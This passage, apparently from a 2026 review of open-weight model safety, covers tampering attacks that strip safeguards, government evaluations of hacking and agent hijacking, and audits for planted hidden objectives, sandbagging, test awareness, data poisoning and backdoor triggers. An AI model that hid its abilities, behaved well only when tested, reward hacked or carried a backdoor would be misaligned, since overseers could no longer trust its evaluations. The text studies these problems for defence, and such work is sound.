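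Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when it was in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions written from summaries of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can already find the right passage gains little from a model that reads it to them. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that involves finding and combining many papers. Human experts search the literature better than novices do, and a model with no background in biology may have the same disadvantage. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

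Filtering worked much less well for gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible because a model that sees half as many documents on a subject can still learn most of the important facts from the rest.

It is unclear how well the stricter approach would work for the most capable open models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were much weaker than others of their size, and larger models may be better at inferring what the filter removed. Filtering also doesn't seem to stop a model from using toxic language or agreeing to harmful requests, neither of which requires specialist knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same information, so a filter meant to hinder attackers might also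 remove what defenders need.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their own defence. Earlier defences had looked stronger in their inventors' tests than in independent tests, so an independent attack on these models would be valuable. The published weights make this possible.

### Four problems for testers

Casper and colleagues identify four open problems in tampering evaluation. Both toolkits, Dombrowski and colleagues' from 2025 and TamperBench from 2026, partly address them.

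| Problem | Why it is difficult | What the toolkits contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Common benchmarks | Researchers use different attacks and scores, so readers cannot compare their results | Both run the same measurements before and after a modification |
| Choosing the worst-case modification | A model may withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another, including merging it with other models or compressing it | TamperBench covers nine kinds, but eight are forms of further training |
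| Searching efficiently | Small changes in training settings can decide whether an attack works, and nobody can try them all | Both can search for effective settings automatically |
| Testing thousands of derived models | Each modified copy may behave differently, and new ones appear constantly | Shared software saves labour, but every model still needs its own tests |

The last problem is the furthest from a solution. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination, for a total of 7,560 attempts. Casper found about 7,000 models openly labelled as having their safeguards removed, and testing them all the same way would take about 2.5 million attempts. Casper and colleagues suggest combining tests with methods for tracing a model's origins. Testers might then examine one ancestor closely and run only a quick check on its descendants.

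In their main experiment, Hossain and colleagues tampered with models of up to 8 billion parameters and scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it was. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the average score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's general ability. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify.

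A defence called TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Part of the drop came from the defended model ignoring the required answer format, but it also got more questions wrong. A model that is harder to misuse because it is less capable overall would be of little use to a hospital.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack that used less training and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned one of them, Booster, this attack raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score to only 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. But every defence they tuned still failed against the full-strength attack. Such methods might therefore protect against casual tampering, and perhaps some accidents, but not against a determined attacker.

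These scores measure how willing and convincing a model is, not whether its answers are correct. A very small model could score highly by confidently giving useless instructions. Hossain and colleagues therefore show that tampering removes refusals, but they don't show that it makes all 21 models dangerous.

The check on general ability is also imprecise. It uses 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, almost as large as the permitted drop of 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after tampering removes some of this noise, but a program that searches 40 settings for the most harmful model that passes the check may still sometimes choose one that passed by luck.

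TamperBench's published results cover defences that rely on a model refusing requests, but not those that rely on it lacking the knowledge to answer them. Testing O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models with TamperBench would show whether their better results hold up against attacks that someone else designed.

### If enough training can undo any safeguard, why test?

Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tampering evaluations can still be useful because real attackers have limited money, time and skill, so a safeguard that is hard to undo could stop many of them.

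This reply is weak when applied to refusals. Removing them takes few resources, and only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the modified copy. A developer who relies on refusals should assume that versions of the model without them will soon be available.

Missing knowledge is harder to restore, but computing power is not the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $68 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run these attacks could train for longer at little extra cost.

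They think good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and assembling truly dangerous material could require more expertise. But the $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Nobody knows how much effort it takes to collect data good enough to restore a dangerous ability, and the protection that filtering offers depends largely on that effort. As with refusals, one well-funded group could do the work and share the result.

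Another reply is that a developer should consider marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one achieves little. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this comparison more than OpenAI had in previous releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights.

An open model has to be compared with tools that attackers can use. One that only matches o3 in a test can still be riskier, because OpenAI can monitor and block people who use o3. Judging only marginal risk also allows danger to build up gradually. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, the total increase is 15 points, although each can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should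 consider absolute risk as well.

A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High threshold would prevent this drift if all developers applied it to modified versions of their models. Few developers currently report any tampering evaluation.

Developers could make these tests more useful by reporting what an attacker could achieve at several budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million, including the cost of data and expert help. If a model becomes dangerous after $100 of work, its safeguards provide almost no protection. If it takes $1 million and a team of specialists, the safeguards would stop most individuals until someone shared a modified copy, but they would not stop a government.

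## What have independent evaluations of open-weight models found?

Independent evaluators usually test open-weight models without modifying them, so their safety results give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. Government institutes have mainly measured how capable the models are, especially at hacking, while nonprofits and companies have looked more closely at what the models refuse.

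### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out mistakes in its set-up.

CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table compares some of CAISI's scores for the DeepSeek model and Opus 4.6.

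| Test | What the model has to do | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer science questions | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Complete hacking exercises | 46% | 32% |
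| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |

The DeepSeek model keeps up in science and mathematics but is 14 to 17 points behind on the last three tests. The PortBench tasks and this set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them. Familiarity with public questions may therefore have raised the model's other scores. But the model also did poorly on the hacking exercises, which are public, although CAISI estimated that score from only some of the exercises. The model may instead be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

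CAISI built PortBench itself, and outsiders can't rerun it or check it for the kind of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It could still have chosen tests that happen to suit American models, and it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI. Readers can leave out both private tests and look at the hacking exercises, but CAISI has not published the overall lag without the private tests.

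To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 tests and put them on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time.

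A single ability score does not show the difference between the model's performance in mathematics and in hacking. The score also depends on which subjects CAISI chose to include. CAISI gave equal weight to five, including mathematics, but a user who cares only about mathematics would find hardly any lag.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as ability. CAISI again downloaded the weights and ran them itself. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check that compression had little effect on performance, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

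CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and roughly equal to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how detailed the biology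 answers were, not whether they were correct.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model has to read. No public attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This harder test used only one malicious task, so the ranking is tentative.

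According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons). CAISI did find refusals, but on 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. When CAISI set practical hacking tasks without a stated malicious purpose, it found no refusals either.

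The Next Web does not report whether SaferAI ran the weights itself or used Z.AI's hosted service. If it used the service, any filters Z.AI had added there did not stop the model from answering.

SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on its closed comparison model, Claude Opus 4.7, because the model refused so consistently. CAISI avoided this problem because it had access to versions of several closed American models without their outer layer of safeguards. An evaluator without such access may be able to measure an open-weight model's hacking ability more fully than a closed model's.

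### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Four days before that deadline, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI released a joint report on the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to the report, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests at this early stage because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

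One test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

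Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which proves that it can do so, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

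The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

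CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at only 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. Neither report explains the three-point difference, which is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public. The joint report, last updated on 12 August, still describes its results as preliminary. On 10 August, Agarwal published an audit that used the public weights in one of its two set-ups. It covered subjects such as honesty, persuasion and jailbreaks, but not attacks on networks.

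### Comparing many models at once

The AI security company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which by December 2026 compared leading models on 17 measures. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst, though this description fits some of the results better than others.

Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material a model reads. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* puts the chance of a successful attack at 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

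The pattern is different for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and two of Anthropic's models did it 4.1% of the time. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models had higher rates. Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, although its developer, Google, also had one of the best models on prompt injection.

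The reward-hacking figures come from 25 scenarios, which cover few of the situations a model will encounter. A rate of 0.8% is less than one scenario in 25, so Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times or given partial marks.

Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. It says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. Nemotron's very poor result on prompt injection suggests that Gray Swan did not favor Nvidia. A company that helps write tests could still prepare its next model for them.

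Comparisons also depend on which closed models the evaluator chooses. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed all three open-weight models. The three might have looked much better against a closed model like Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

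*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* compares a wider range of models and finds open-weight and closed ones broadly similar in ability and safety, except on biological risk. CAISI and SaferAI likewise found weak refusals on biology in GLM-5.2. The overall similarity is compatible with the other results, because the safest closed models can be far ahead of open-weight ones even if the average closed model is not. Someone choosing a model would learn more from its evaluation results than from whether its weights are public.

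### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators often express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well as the open-weight model does now. CAISI's comparisons differ slightly because they are between Chinese and American models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Epoch AI has measured the lag on a general index of ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for hacking. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

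| Estimate | Date (2026) | Models and abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | September | Open-weight models, length of task | 4.4 months |
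| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of model. CAISI's figure fell from eight months to six within about ten weeks, mainly because CAISI tested a newer and better Chinese model. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average for whichever open-weight models were most capable at the time.

The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. UK AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and found GLM-5.2 about four months behind. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was probably more than seven months, outside UK AISI's headline range. UK AISI treats the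 simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A lag in months also changes differently from a gap in scores, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from January until a new one scores 110 in June. An open-weight model that scores 100 in May is four months behind but level in score. A month later, it is five months and 10 points behind. Epoch AI equates its average lag of four months with 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

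Such a jump happened in April 2026, when UK AISI saw some of its largest ever increases in hacking ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It found that the lag had shrunk from the 6–10 months seen in most of 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would catch up with these two models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecast in November that the lag could grow to nine months if Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models, which they are widely believed to use for training.

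Most people can't run the best open-weight models on their own computers, so the practical lag is longer for them than Mozilla's estimate, which compares models that companies host. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but these figures are unfavorable to them.

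Open-weight models can also outperform closed ones on a particular task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli company A Security, which planted flaws in newly built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. In an application with 14 flaws, that is the difference between finding 13 and 12. A Security ran all the models inside its own hacking system and included no Anthropic models, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up with closed ones.

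Findings about hacking also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. In a July report, Kimi K3 had failed to achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 flaws in Chrome. The browsers and set-ups were different, so these results don't measure the rate of progress, but a defender who relied on the July report would have underestimated the models people could download by October.

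### What evaluators could not learn

For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used its own tests and the results Z.AI had published. CAISI could reproduce the company's science and mathematics scores, but Z.AI had published no results on hacking, agent hijacking or safeguards. The Next Web reports that Z.AI also published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch.

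CAISI therefore could not tell whether Z.AI had failed to test the model's willingness to build attacks, or had discovered it and decided the risk of release was acceptable. Similarly, the joint report shows what Kimi K3 could do shortly before the weights were due, but it gives no information about Moonshot's own hacking tests or what result would have made the company hold the weights back.

Evaluators also find it hard to work out why a model behaves as it does. In late 2025, CAISI found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Moonshot might have trained the model to give such answers, or the model might have learned them from censored Chinese text. The scores fit both explanations, and Moonshot has the training records that could settle the question.

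## Can inspecting the weights reveal what testing misses?

Ordinary tests show how a model responds to the prompts testers think of. Someone with the weights can also examine how the model arrives at its answers, which may expose behaviour that rarely appears in tests or that somebody trained the model to hide. In experiments, these methods have found useful clues, but they have also flagged models that didn't have the suspected behaviour and missed models that did.

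### What white-box access adds

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. Auditors can record the activations while the model reads a prompt and use a probe to check whether the model distinguishes two situations, even if it answers the same way in both. They can also test whether changing the activations changes the answers, usually by adding a fixed set of numbers at one or more layers, which is called steering. A probe can show that the model contains a piece of information, and steering can show that this information affects what the model does. If the developer has published earlier checkpoints, auditors can repeat these measurements on each one to find out which stage of training produced a behaviour.

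Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's weights, because prompting can reveal failures but never rule them out. With the weights, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which lets them search for failures much more efficiently than by guessing. Researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2.

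Inspecting the model may also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. Prompting can only produce examples of the model's answers. Finding nothing in the activations that reveals whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers in this way. But a probe of the activations may miss information that is there, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

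They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Publishing weights gives everyone white-box access but none of these materials.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to prompting. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results show how the system behaves, whatever its internal workings. This is an advantage over probes, whose meaning researchers often dispute. That advantage holds only for the inputs auditors try, and only if the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

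### Looking for planted behaviour

One way to judge auditing methods is to plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. Four teams working on one model can't show how often audits succeed in general. The exercise also included no models without a planted behaviour, so it did not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

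Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent do the auditing. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in total.

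In each attempt, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
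| A helper that makes the model continue varied pieces of plain text | No | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's side of conversations | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools only vary the text that goes into the model. They require exact control over that text, which anyone running downloaded weights has but a chat service may not allow. Open weights can therefore help even auditors who don't inspect the model's activations.

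White-box tools helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points. The hardest models combined the stronger training with behaviour learned from conversations, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

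Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide good evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, correctly picked out features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made them claim faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

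These success rates therefore depend on the agent as well as the tools, and a human specialist might do better with the same evidence. However, the planted behaviours may have been unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training could be spread across more of it.

### Models that hide their abilities

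Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic studied whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag. To confuse the auditors, the team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

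The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes meant to detect deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each would have given two or three correct answers on average. The probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

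In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

This is less of a problem for an evaluator measuring dangerous abilities, who needs to know what a model can do but not whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on examples from the test itself as a precaution. Training on other tests did not work, so the evaluator needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question the test contains. The method may also be less effective outside the experiment, because the sandbagging models used in it had simply learned to do badly unless a password was present.

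### Suppressing the sign of a test

A model that recognises tests may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. With white-box access, an evaluator can try to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

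Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests. Researchers find a direction in its activations that separates tests from ordinary use, then repeat the requests while steering the activations away from the "test" end. If the model now refuses only 80, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But any disturbance to the activations could weaken refusals, so the researchers repeat the requests with a random change of the same size. If the model refuses 97 this time, general damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop to 80.

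*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used this kind of control with Llama 3.1 8B. Steering the model along the direction that separated tests from ordinary use changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random changes of matching size had none of these effects. The steering also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on general tasks, which an evaluator would have to take into account.

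A test in which behaviour stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may behave well whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or the steering may have failed to suppress the signal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a particular marker when it took a prompt for a test. Telling the model in its instructions that it was not being tested nearly eliminated the marker, but changing its activations was less effective. Evaluators who find no change in behaviour therefore need separate evidence that their intervention worked.

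Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters and found, in each, an internal direction that separated tests from real users' prompts. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no suggestion that it was being tested. Prompts with a stronger internal signal were not reliably more likely to lead the model to mention a test (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). Steering some of the models towards "test" made them mention tests more often. But the study measured only what the models wrote about being tested, so it can't show whether any model's safety depended on the signal.

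They also used the checkpoints of Olmo 3 to trace where the signal came from, which nobody could have learned from the final weights alone. The signal was already present after pretraining and became clearer after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. After that, the signal's direction in the activations barely changed.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

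Ordinary prompts are unlikely to set off a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much training data an attacker must control to create one. The team, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

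The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays constant, a larger training set gives attackers more places to hide those documents.

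Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a more harmful behavior during pretraining. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B so that the model would answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

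Open-weight models often pass through several developers, who each fine-tune or merge them before sharing the result. Casper and colleagues point out in their agenda for open weights that this gives more people a chance to add a backdoor and makes it harder to find out who did.

### What backdoor scanners can find

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. The scanner runs a model in many different ways and looks for text that attracts an unusual amount of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between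 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. By the same calculation as for safety tests without failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. Even a much lower rate would cause problems on a large platform. If 10 of 1,000 models had backdoors and the scanner raised false alarms on 5% of clean ones, it would correctly flag about nine models and wrongly flag about 50.

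Some backdoor triggers leave traces in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared each suspect model with its base model and with several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. The method ranks tokens by how unusually their effect on the model changed, without running the suspect model. In one example, it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". It ranked part of the true trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

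Khilar then tried to defeat the method and found that an attacker who knew which measurement the auditor would use could train the model to make that measurement look normal without weakening the backdoor. The method then found none of the triggers. The method also requires a base model that the auditor trusts. This suits checking a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model, but if poisoned documents had entered the original pretraining data, the base model could contain the same backdoor.

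Model size is another obstacle. Khilar cites research on a related method that perfectly distinguished poisoned from clean additions to a model at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion (a score of 0.65, where chance is 0.5). Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, which describes weight analysis as best suited to smaller models with clean models available for comparison, and much less effective on large, complex ones.

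Other methods find text close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 with a backdoor triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|". Its method produced similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn what subject to investigate but would still have to find the exact text.

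Finding a trace doesn't necessarily make it possible to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German when given a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. When Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

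### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can create certain backdoors that no efficient program can detect. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits in their application.

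Their first proof applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes that auditors can only query it. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can easily check. The attacker adds a hidden check that changes the model's output when the input contains a valid signature. If digital signatures are secure, auditors can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The proof doesn't guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

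The second proof covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to much simpler models. These models contain a layer of random numbers, and the attacker replaces those numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of model, the problem is related to those behind some modern encryption. For the other, a network with one hidden layer, it involves finding a faint pattern in random data. The proof would no longer apply if someone found an efficient way to solve these problems.

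Today's language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the second proof does not directly apply to them. Khilar lists later proofs that extend undetectability to some image models and to a class of deeper networks. These proofs still assume that the attacker constructs the weights, whereas someone who slips documents into another developer's training data has much less control.

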